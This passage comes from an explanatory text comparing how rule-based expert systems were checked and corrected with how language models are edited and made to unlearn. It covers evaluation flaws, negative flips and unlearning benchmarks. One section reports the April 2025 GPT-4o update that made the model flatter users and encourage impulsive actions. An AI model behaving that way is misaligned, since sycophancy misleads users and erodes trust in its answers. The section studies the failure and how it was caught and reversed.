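In each of these experiments, researchers found out what an edit had changed by asking the edited model questions. A network contains no record of which belief supports which, so they had nothing like CHECK's chart to consult first. Tools can make the questioning more systematic. *RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, presents one that generates questions for measuring how far a change spreads. It can show, for example, whether removing knowledge of virology has also damaged a model's answers about allergies.

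*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tries to predict how an edit will spread by comparing the weight changes that would make the model more likely to state the edited fact with those that would make it more likely to state a related one. The more similar the two sets of changes, the more often the related fact changed to match the edit. This could help a developer decide what to test, but it is a poor substitute for a justification. Similarity is symmetric, whereas in the thyroid example the ward code supported the choice of normal range but not the reverse. Two facts may also have similar weight changes when neither is a reason for the other.

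Developers can supply reasons during training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, a document it uses to train its Claude models. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the company replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. For example, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The insecure-code experiment gives some support to this approach, since the code's apparent purpose affected what the model learned from it.

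Suppose Anthropic decided that one of the reasons it had used in training a model no longer held. An employee could search the constitution for passages that relied on that reason, as a maintainer could search a rule base. But the trained model contains no dependency record linking the reason to the behaviour it helped produce, so no program could withdraw the behaviour that depended on that reason alone. Anthropic would have to revise the text, retrain the model and test how its behaviour had changed.

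## How do you check that a change did no harm?

Knowledge engineers could check a changed rule by having another program compare it with the rest of the rule base, or by running the system on cases to see whether its answers were still right. A developer who has edited a neural network can only run it on cases, and the result depends on which questions they ask and how they mark the answers.

### Comparing rules with one another

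ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on treating patients in trials of experimental therapies. Its developers wrote a program that could check the rules before the system itself was ready to run. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, list the faults it looked for:

- conflict: two rules apply to the same case but reach different conclusions
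- redundancy: two rules apply to the same case and reach the same conclusion
- subsumption: two rules reach the same conclusion, but one has extra conditions, so it adds nothing
- missing rules: a case needs a decision and no rule supplies one

ONCOCIN's rules were easier to check than MYCIN's because they had no certainty factors and each one specified the drug or treatment it was for. The checker gathered all the rules for deciding the same thing for the same treatment, found the facts used in their conditions, and made a table of every combination of those facts.

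In one example, seven rules used three facts about the patient to set the dose of Cytoxan, a cancer drug, in a drug combination called CVP. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had caused any errors.

| Blood counts high enough for a full dose? | First cycle of treatment? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
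| yes | yes | yes | 80 | no problem |
| no | yes | yes | 67, 667 | redundancy |
| yes | yes | no | 76 | no problem |
| no | yes | no | none | missing rule |
| yes | no | yes | 82 | no problem |
| no | no | yes | 69, 600 | conflict |
| yes | no | no | 76 | no problem |
| no | no | no | none | missing rule |

Rule 76 covers every patient with adequate blood counts, so it overlaps with rules 80 and 82. The checker did not report a conflict because rule 76 was a default rule, which ONCOCIN tried only when the ordinary rules had failed.

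The conflict between rules 69 and 600 could have affected a patient. Rule 69 reduces the dose because blood counts are low, while rule 600 gives the dose that rule 82 gives when counts are adequate. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the dose would have depended on which rule it tried first. An oncologist would probably suspect rule 600, but the checker could not determine which rule was wrong. For each missing rule, the checker could print the conditions in English and leave the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

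Of the problems found by checking the rules, only a conflict was certain to be a mistake. Redundant rules did no harm in ONCOCIN until somebody changed one and forgot the other, although in MYCIN they would have caused the same evidence to be counted twice. A "missing" rule might concern a patient who could not exist, such as a pregnant man. An expert therefore had to review the results.

*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, reports that the checker, in use, identified rules the oncologist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, which usually arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong treatment. Once, it proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of facts. While discussing why the combination was meaningless, the team realised that several yes-or-no facts would be better as different values of a single fact.

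Lockheed's CHECK program looked for more kinds of fault. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) lists rules that form a loop, conditions that nothing can satisfy, and conclusions that nothing uses. A misspelling can cause the last of these, because rules that test for "professor" can't use the conclusion "profesor". Either program would probably have reported the two versions of rule 11400 in the thyroid file as a conflict.

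### What later checkers added

Both programs mainly compared pairs of rules, so they could miss a fault that depended on a chain of rules. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) compares them with three later checkers. One of these, KB-Reducer from AT&T, worked out which sets of inputs could lead to each conclusion. Suppose a university has one rule that classes every enrolled member as a student and another that classes every member who teaches as staff, and someone has declared that nobody can be both. KB-Reducer would report that an enrolled member who teaches is classed as both.

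Declarations like this let a program find faults that it can't detect from the form of the rules alone. If a maintainer had declared that a blood test cannot be both missing and normal, a checker could have reported the impossible condition in thyroid rule 10550.

Following whole chains took much longer than comparing pairs. KB-Reducer needed ten hours of computing time to check 570 rules. Looking for gaps was harder still. One rule base had 49 inputs with three possible values each, which gives 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³, combinations. ONCOCIN's checker would have had to list all of them. COVER, a checker from Preece's own group, tried only about 11,000. It combined inputs only if the existing rules connected them, and once it had found a gap, it did not list the larger combinations that contained it. So COVER could miss a gap if the author of the rules had never thought of connecting two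 facts.

COVER let a maintainer choose how much to check. Its simplest checks might take a few minutes, so a maintainer could run them after adding a few rules. The full check often took hours, and Preece and colleagues expected people to run it only after major changes.

None of these programs could check whether a rule was true. If every dose in the Cytoxan table had been ten times too high, but exactly one rule had covered each combination, ONCOCIN's checker would have reported no problems. Even when a checker found a real fault, a maintainer could mistake its cause. Preece and colleagues point out that a rule may look redundant only because a different rule lacks a condition. Deleting that rule would then remove correct knowledge and leave the faulty rule in place.

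Checking whether rules are true requires comparing them with something outside the rule base. *Two Aspects of the Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Bench-Capon, Coenen and colleagues, describes tools for doing this in a system that handled insurance claims against British Coal. The system's developers linked each rule to the passage of legislation or other text it came from. When a test case went wrong, a maintainer could follow the links from the faulty rule to its source and see who had written it and when. When a source changed, a second tool followed the links forward to everything that might need revising. Whether a rule based on legislation is true depends mostly on whether it agrees with the text, but medical rules based on an expert's experience had no such text to be checked against.

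### MYCIN's overnight tests

MYCIN's developers tested their rules on patients' cases. *Knowledge Engineering* gives their routine in six steps:

1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The knowledge engineer makes the changes.
3. The knowledge engineer runs one or more old cases.
4. If an old case now goes wrong, they discuss it and return to step 1.
5. The expert tries new cases until a problem appears.
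6. If a substantial number of new cases cause no problems, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

The team thought a rule checker like ONCOCIN's could serve as step 2a, because it could catch a contradiction long before any test case revealed it.

For step 3, MYCIN's developers built an indexed library of cases that MYCIN could run overnight. The test software recorded every difference a set of changes made to MYCIN's advice, and the knowledge engineer checked these differences for harm. This is a regression test, in which old cases are rerun after a change to see whether anything that worked has broken. Ripple-down rules later made a similar test part of adding each rule, by comparing new cases with stored cornerstone cases.

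A difference in the record was not necessarily a fault, since the expert might have intended it or the old advice might have been wrong. EMYCIN, the general tool based on MYCIN, made this easier to judge by storing the answers an expert had accepted as correct. When a new version gave a different answer, EMYCIN showed how the new version had reached that answer and why it had not reached the stored one.

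Repeating the cycle took a lot of time, which the team considered one of the main problems in building an expert system. Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors.

### R1 before and after release

Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second, and about an hour on each of the others. After every ten orders, McDermott and an engineer at Digital fixed the mistakes, and R1 processed the orders it had gotten wrong again.

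R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them concerned details that Digital's human configurers did not even work out. The experts were impressed and recommended that Digital start using R1. People at the company expected it to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon.

From May to December 1980, however, the factories sent in problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell into five groups of roughly equal size:

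- a wrong description of a component in the database
- wrong knowledge in the rules
- missing knowledge in the rules
- a mistake in the data that someone had given R1
- a misunderstanding by the person reporting the problem, when R1 had made no mistake

If the five groups were equal and no order had more than one problem, R1's rules or database were at fault in about 24% of orders. The 12 mistakes in the first 50 orders also work out to 24%. These rough figures suggest that fixing the 12 mistakes had done little to prevent others, because new orders needed knowledge that the first 50 had not. McDermott concluded that R1 had been "a very inexperienced configurer" that had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

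Orders had also become more complicated, and McDermott's group had rewritten the whole program in the meantime. McDermott mentions no second formal test after the rewrite. Changes in how people reported problems may also have mattered. Experts had rejected very few configurations early in 1980, but from May the factories had a form for reporting problems, and more factories were using R1.

About a fifth of the reports about R1 did not describe a fault, so acting on every report would have damaged correct rules. The engineer who maintained the component database therefore examined each report before anybody changed anything. He passed database errors to the people who collected data and faulty rules to those who maintained the program. The process development staff dealt with misunderstandings and bad input. McDermott called the reports "extremely valuable" and saw them as a way of testing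 R1 continuously.

### Why editing methods scored too high

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the usual way of scoring edited language models greatly overstates how often edits succeed. They tested three models on 19,249 general knowledge questions and used six editing methods to try to correct each model's wrong answers, one at a time. On average, 96% of the edits succeeded by the usual scoring, but only 39% did when the models had to answer as they would for a user.

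Researchers identified four differences between the usual test and real use. For example, an edit might be meant to make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics.

- The usual test repeats the exact question used for the edit, with nothing before it. In practice, a question often comes with instructions.
- It supplies the correct answer as the model goes along. If the model starts with the wrong name, the test replaces it with "Wilhelm" and asks only for what comes next. This is called teacher forcing.
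- It gives partial credit for each part of the name that matches.
- It cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides any mistakes that follow.

The table shows how the scores for Llama-3-8B fell as Yang and colleagues removed these advantages one after another, using 3,000 of the questions.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
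| Instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Also no correct words supplied | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Also no partial credit | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Also no cut-off | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

GRACE lost more than half of its successes when instructions came before the question, probably because the instructions moved the hidden vector outside the radius of the stored correction. A similar difference in the test might also explain why GRACE scored zero in Singh's experiments.

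For ROME and MEMIT, removing the cut-off had the largest effect. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, or added something irrelevant or false. One model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". A user would see the whole reply, and software cannot cut it off at the right length without knowing the correct answer, although such a model has arguably still learned the fact.

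Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits to each model, one after another. Success in realistic use then averaged about 9%. Fine-tuning did best, at 41%, while ROME and MEMIT were below 1%. The usual scoring method would at least have exposed the failure of ROME and MEMIT, since neither scored above 12% on it.

### Perfect edit scores from a ruined model

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found a failure that did not show up in the usual scores. After 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and editing method had fallen to about 25% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam where guessing among the four answers to each question would score 25%. The three were AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT on Mistral-7B, and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, on Mistral-7B. Throughout, edit success stayed at 1.00, the highest possible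 score, and locality looked normal.

This can happen when a test checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, because a model can pass without being able to answer an exam question. Yang and colleagues required the models to produce the right words, which may be why the models' scores fell when they broke.

The AlphaEdit result is surprising because Fang and colleagues found no loss of general ability after 3,000 edits to a different model. Anand mostly used published settings, but used 20,000 text samples instead of 100,000 to estimate which knowledge to protect. The smaller sample may have left more of the model unprotected, so the result is weak evidence that AlphaEdit usually fails this early. It is much stronger evidence of a flaw in the tests, which should have detected a ruined model whatever the cause.

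Adding a general exam would catch this kind of failure. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already used several such exams in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* to show that most editing methods of the time preserved a model's abilities for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, the models produced only empty answers or random characters.

But editing can also damage a model without changing its exam score. In another of Anand's experiments, a gentler version of LoRA left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75% after 1,000 edits. Anand then asked the model about unedited facts, giving it a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each. Accuracy fell from 59% before editing to 47% afterwards. In a related test, random weight changes of the same size barely affected the model's ability to choose between its own knowledge and a document.

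This test was deliberately hard, because every question came with conflicting documents. The model had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, which is another sign of damage. Still, many developers keep a model up to date by giving it documents to read, and those who also edit its weights should check that it can still tell which documents to believe.

### Negative flips

Even a good exam can hide harm if the developer looks only at the average score. Suppose that an old model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and a new version answers 92%. The improvement could look like this:

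| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

The new version corrects 70 mistakes but makes 50 new ones. These 50 are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as

negative flip rate = number of negative flips / number of all cases

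Suppose an update fixes 7% of 1,000 test cases and breaks 5% that the model previously got right. Accuracy rises by the difference, 2 percentage points. The accuracy before and after would be the same if the update had fixed 20 cases and broken none, or fixed 100 and broken 80. The higher average doesn't help someone who relied on the cases that broke.

Negative flips, where a new model gets wrong what the old one got right, are common even without a deliberate change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements favoured each model, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images. These new errors are a serious drawback of retraining a model to fix a few old ones.

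Developers can reduce negative flips, which are errors on inputs the old model classified correctly, while training the new model. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model, with extra weight on the images the old model had classified correctly. In one test, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the overall error rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

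In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found negative flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong, when they replaced a language model with a newer one and repeated the same fine-tuning for tasks such as mathematics and summarising conversations. Their training method reduced these flips by up to 40%. They also argue for counting changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. Locality scores already count these changes, but give them the same weight as negative flips. A developer deciding whether to release an edited model would want to see the two separately.

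### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had many tests for its ChatGPT updates, but in April 2025 it released an update that it had to withdraw within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but also fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that it had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

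OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. MYCIN's developers had a similar problem with rules that were reasonable separately but together gave a conclusion too much weight.

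Before the release, the update had gone through four kinds of check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | generally good |
| Conversations with expert testers | some thought the behaviour felt "slightly off" |
| Safety tests, mainly for harm by malicious users | did not cover sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | users seemed to like it |

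None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The update scored well, but testers had doubts about it. OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The trial was poorly suited to detecting this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it partly by whether users approved. If people like being flattered, both the training and the trial will favour a flattering model. The expert testers were useful because they compared the model's behaviour with what OpenAI wanted from it, rather than with what pleased them.

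OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' opinions, and be prepared to block a release because of the model's personality or reliability, even when the scores were good. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before general release. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to describe even small updates and their known limitations in future.

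A new test for sycophancy will catch the same fault if it returns, just as the 50 orders in R1's first trial could show whether the same 12 mistakes had come back. The test may not reveal the next unexpected fault. OpenAI acknowledged that real use would continue to reveal problems its tests had missed.

### Using the older checks on networks

Developers can use the method behind MYCIN's case library almost unchanged. They can save the question that prompted each edit, add questions that the edit should not affect, and rerun them all after every change. They should let the model write complete answers and include some questions that come with instructions or conflicting documents.

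A record of differences is also possible for a language model, but reading it takes more work. MYCIN's advice was a short list of organisms and drugs, so any change was easy to see. Two replies from a chatbot can differ in almost every word and both be right. A language model's output is also often partly random, so an answer can change even when the weights have not. A developer can turn this randomness off for the test and use another model to judge whether each answer is correct. Yang and colleagues did both, and compared their judge's decisions with people's before relying on it.

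User reports can also be used to check learned models, but a thumbs-down contains less information than Digital's form did. R1's supervisors compared its diagrams with what they knew about the hardware, and an engineer looked for the cause of each problem before anyone changed the program. OpenAI trained directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals, without anyone checking in each case whether the user was right. Users who enjoy flattery also have little reason to report it.

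Learned models have no close counterpart to the static rule checkers. A developer who stores corrections outside the weights could search them for two that give different answers to the same question, but this would check only the corrections, not the model. The search for missing rules is even harder to copy. ONCOCIN's checker could list all eight kinds of patient in the Cytoxan example because the rules depended on only three facts. Nobody can list every question people might ask a chatbot, so a developer cannot find the gaps in its knowledge by working through a table.

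## Is deleting knowledge harder than correcting it?

Deletion is harder to check than correction in both rule bases and networks, although removing a rule is at least easy. A maintainer who corrects an answer can test for the new one, but the only way to check a deletion is to look for the old answer and not find it.

### Three rules and a choice

Suppose a hospital wants its program to stop working out from a clinic appointment that a patient has diabetes. The program has three relevant rules:

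1. If the patient attends the Tuesday clinic, the patient has diabetes.
2. If the patient attends the Tuesday clinic, the patient takes insulin.
3. If the patient takes insulin, the patient has diabetes.

Deleting rule 1 leaves the other rules unchanged. But the program still concludes that a Tuesday patient has diabetes, because rule 2 leads to insulin and rule 3 leads from insulin to diabetes. The maintainer must also delete rule 2 or rule 3.

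| Rules deleted | Tuesday patient takes insulin? | Tuesday patient has diabetes? | Another patient, known to take insulin, has diabetes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 and 2 | no conclusion | no conclusion | yes |
| 1 and 3 | yes | no conclusion | no conclusion |

Either pair of deletions works, and neither removes more than it has to. Rule 3 should be deleted if an anaesthetist relies on the program to list patients who take insulin, and rule 2 if a dietitian relies on it to find diabetics among the other patients. The rules do not determine which pair to delete, so belief revision theory adds a ranking from outside logic.

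A correction would have made the leftover path easier to notice. If the maintainer had replaced rule 1 with a rule that Tuesday patients do *not* have diabetes, rules 2 and 3 would have contradicted it, and a checker that follows chains of rules could have reported the conflict. Deleting rule 1 left nothing for the old conclusion to contradict, so the checker would have had no conflict to report.

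Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied the same problem in an invented family of 100 people, with 400 relationships and 48 rules connecting them. Under one rule, if X's husband is Z, and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. A program that deleted the identity of Camila's child could therefore infer it again from the facts about her husband and his son. The researchers call a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from what remains. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of deletions that would achieve this, and a single fact could require more than ten deletions.

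### Deleting records and removing capabilities

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a formal version of the usual standard for networks, a model trained without the forget set. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of examples, so the same data can produce many different models. Exact unlearning requires the whole range of possible results to match:

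distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

Approximate unlearning allows some distance between the two distributions. A common version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to limit what a computation reveals about any one record. For every set S of possible models, it requires

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

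and the same with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that retraining would produce 10% of the time must come up between about 9% and 11% of the time.

Some methods meet the exact standard by design. SISA, from 2021, splits the data into separate parts and trains a model on each, so deleting a record requires retraining only one model. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), such methods are generally impractical at the scale of modern language models, where even partial retraining takes too much compute.

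The formal definition suits a request to delete particular records, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to remove a capability. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw something very like him because the data included people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. Perfectly deleting the copyrighted images from a model would produce one like CommonCanvas, and Disney's lawyers might still object to it.

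Deleting records can also remove more than a developer wants. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. If the data made the model better at mathematics in general, removing the data's influence would remove that improvement too. A model that merely refused to answer the questions in the dataset would keep it.

Removing a capability also requires someone to decide where the capability ends. A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of how to make bombs must choose how much ordinary chemistry to remove with it, and no list of training records can settle that choice. Yoon and colleagues would therefore keep the word "unlearning" for deleting specified records. Triantafillou and colleagues draw the same distinction, but they call deleting specified records "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing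 a capability.

### How the main methods work

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that most unlearning methods adjust the weights to minimise a sum of two terms. One term rewards forgetting, and the other penalises mistakes on a sample of data that the model should retain. Some methods add a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. If p is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, training lowers the loss, -log p, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. With a retention term, the developer minimises

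-loss(forget set) + λ × loss(retained data)

where λ sets the importance of retention. The trouble is that -log p has no upper limit. The method keeps pushing just as hard after the unwanted answer has become extremely unlikely, and can ruin the model's general use of language.

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer and compares its probability with p₀, the probability under the original model. It minimises

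(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The gradient of this loss with respect to log p is 2r/(1 + r), where r = (p/p₀)^β, so it shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The table uses β = 0.1, the value Wu and colleagues chose.

| p/p₀ | Push from gradient ascent | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.02 |

These ratios are less extreme than they look. If each token in a 20-token answer becomes ten times less likely, the whole answer becomes 10²⁰ times less likely, and by then NPO has nearly stopped lowering its probability.

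**RMU** changes the model's internal states instead of its answers. It chooses a layer and a fixed random direction u, and minimises

‖h(forget text) - c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retained text) - h₀(retained text)‖²

where h is the hidden vector at that layer, h₀ is the same vector in the original model, and c and α are strengths that the developer sets. The first term moves the vectors for unwanted subjects towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps other vectors where they were. As Xu and colleagues point out, the second term protects only what the retained sample covers. A model trained without the unwanted text would have no reason to produce scrambled vectors, so RMU does not aim at the formal definition at all.

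Developers can also delete a fact by replacing it, which makes deletion a form of correction. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) remaps the unwanted knowledge to a "predefined safe state", which gives developers a new answer to test for. But overwriting an answer does not show that the data's other effects are gone.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Researchers released the three best-known tests in 2024.

| Test | What the model should forget | How researchers measure forgetting | How they look for damage |
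|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | some of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each | comparison of answer probabilities with a model never trained on those authors | questions about the other authors |
| MUSE | Harry Potter books or BBC news | whether the model continues the text word for word, answers questions about it, or reveals that it was training data | questions about text the model should retain |
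| WMDP | knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or computer attacks | accuracy on 3,668 multiple-choice questions | MMLU, the general exam |

TOFU and MUSE include a retrained model for comparison, because researchers can add the unwanted text by fine-tuning and then repeat the fine-tuning without it. WMDP has no such model because hazardous knowledge comes from a model's general training. It tests only whether a capability has weakened. MUSE also tests larger deletions and repeated deletion requests.

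Comparing against a retrained model matters because a lower score is not always better. The retrained model may still answer some of the questions, so a model that refuses them all scores lower but behaves less like the retrained one. Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers used TOFU without this comparison and only counted failures to answer.

Rankings of deletion methods depend heavily on what a researcher measures. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison on TOFU in which a form of gradient ascent strongly suppressed the unwanted answers but scored badly on privacy, because it had moved the model away from the retrained one. The method moved ahead when privacy was left out of the total. On WMDP, one recent method reduced average accuracy on the biology and computing questions to 35%, where guessing would give 25%, while keeping at least 95% of the original MMLU score. That is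 a large reduction, but the model, Zephyr-7B, dates from 2023. In November 2026, *Forget What Comes Next* still used it, along with the equally old Llama-2-7B. These results may not hold for the much larger models that companies now sell.

### Evidence that the knowledge is still there

Good scores on these tests often do not hold when conditions change. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly forgotten content returned when someone reworded a question or asked it in another language. It also returned after a little further training on other material, or after a developer compressed the model to make it cheaper to run. This suggests that the method blocked access to the knowledge but left it in the weights. Some facts are easy to guess or learn anew, so the evidence is strongest when a model trained without the data does not produce the same content after the same changes.

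In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in agents, which are models that use tools and work in several steps. They planted invented personal details, such as dates of birth, and looked for them in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, summaries and final answers. None of 20 published methods demonstrably removed a detail from the weights. Some left it easy to obtain, some made the agent unusable, and others failed to match a retrained model. One method that trained the model to refuse resisted the tests, but Yu and colleagues could not confirm that the knowledge was gone. The only approach that forgot selectively worked by garbling the input, so it removed nothing from the weights.

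They also report that agents revealed details on 22 to 86% of questions in cases where tests like TOFU and MUSE would find no leak. Those details were in the prompt or in a database that the agent could search, so changing the weights could not have removed them. This is a good reason to check the whole system, but not evidence that weight-based methods fail to remove knowledge from the weights.

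A model can infer a deleted fact from the facts that remain, as in the three-rule example. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on their invented family and tried to delete 55 facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove a target fact without much damage. But none of the four methods they tried could, on average, remove 80% of a minimal set of supporting facts while leaving 80% of the other facts intact.

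Larger and newer models have the same difficulty. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, worked with facts from the Harry Potter books, such as that Ron and Ginny are siblings, which also follows from their having the same parents. They searched each model for chains of facts that supported a target. They then compared three choices of what to delete: the target alone, the target with every supporting fact, or the target with the cheapest set of facts that would break every chain they had found. The cost of deleting a fact was the model's confidence in it. These are the results for NPO with a retention term:

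| Model | Facts deleted | Weakening of supporting chains (0 to 1) | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | target only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | cheapest cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma4-31B | target only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma4-31B | all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma4-31B | cheapest cut | 0.58 | 84% |

The minimum cut is a sensible compromise, and it automates the choice between rule 2 and rule 3. But it bases that choice on the model's confidence, which is a poor guide to how much anyone needs the fact. The search also missed some chains. It found at least one for 93% of the targets in Gemma and 96% in Qwen. The average weakening in Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.73 when the number of targets rose from 50 to 200.

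### When is suppression enough?

*SoK* (2025) describes suppression as the more pragmatic option because complete and permanent erasure is hard to guarantee. Whether suppression is good enough depends on what the person asking for deletion wants to prevent.

Suppression can be enough when the harm comes from people seeing the output. In 2019 the European Union's highest court ruled on a "right to be forgotten" request to Google. As Bogen and colleagues explain, Google had to keep the information out of search results in the relevant countries but did not necessarily have to delete it from storage. Copyright is partly similar. If the complaint is that a model produces near-copies of a picture, a court might accept a method that reliably stops them. Suppression can also work when there is no record of the person to delete, as when a model infers someone's illness from what it learned about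 similar people, none of whom objected.

Suppression is not enough when the law or a contract requires removing the data itself. Someone who never agreed to the use of their medical records has the same complaint whether or not the model repeats them. Suppression also falls short when even a determined attacker must be unable to recover a capability. A filter on the answers protects only a system that the developer controls, so it is useless once the developer has released the weights. A filter that blocks a person's address may itself need the address to be stored somewhere.

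### Editing out memorised text

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method meant to stop this with very small changes to the weights. The method starts from a known case, such as a model that continues "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a" with the rest of Jane Austen's sentence.

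Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a·v to the hidden vector, where a is how active the neuron is and v is its output vector, a fixed list of numbers. Setting a to zero would remove all of the neuron's effects. Hakimi and colleagues leave a alone and change v so that the neuron no longer makes one particular token in the memorised passage more likely. They try to keep its effect on all other tokens the same, but cannot do so exactly because the vocabulary has many more tokens than v has numbers.

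For each token, they can calculate the fraction, c, of the requested change that the edit will achieve. At their usual setting, the edit multiplies the neuron's support for the token by 1 - 21c. When c is 0.2, the multiplier is -3.2 and the neuron suppresses the token, but when c is 0.03, the multiplier is 0.37 and the neuron still promotes it. In a simple version that edited one position in each passage, all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable. The full method therefore looks for positions where an edit will achieve the most for its size.

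One deletion method was tested on 634 passages that OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, could reproduce. A passage counted as recoverable if any of 21 attempts to generate it came close to the original. When each passage was edited separately, five changes per passage left 24% recoverable, and 20 changes left 2%. An earlier method, REVS, made about 376 changes per passage and left 32% recoverable.

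Each edit did little damage to ordinary text, but it also disrupted correct predictions of the token involved. In other sentences where that token was the right continuation, five changes disrupted 19% of correct predictions and 20 disrupted 53%, compared with 4% for REVS.

Making 100 edits to one model without restoring the weights between edits did much more damage. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, which was 16.6 before editing. The results are averages over three orders of the same passages.

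| Method | Perplexity after 50 edits | Perplexity after 100 edits | Change in question-answering accuracy after 100 edits | Passages still recoverable after 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five changes per passage | 17.9 | 69.5 | -15.3 points | 3.7% |
| 20 changes per passage | 19.8 | 271.8 | -16.2 points | 0.3% |
| REVS | 17.6 | 18.7 | -0.8 points | 26.0% |

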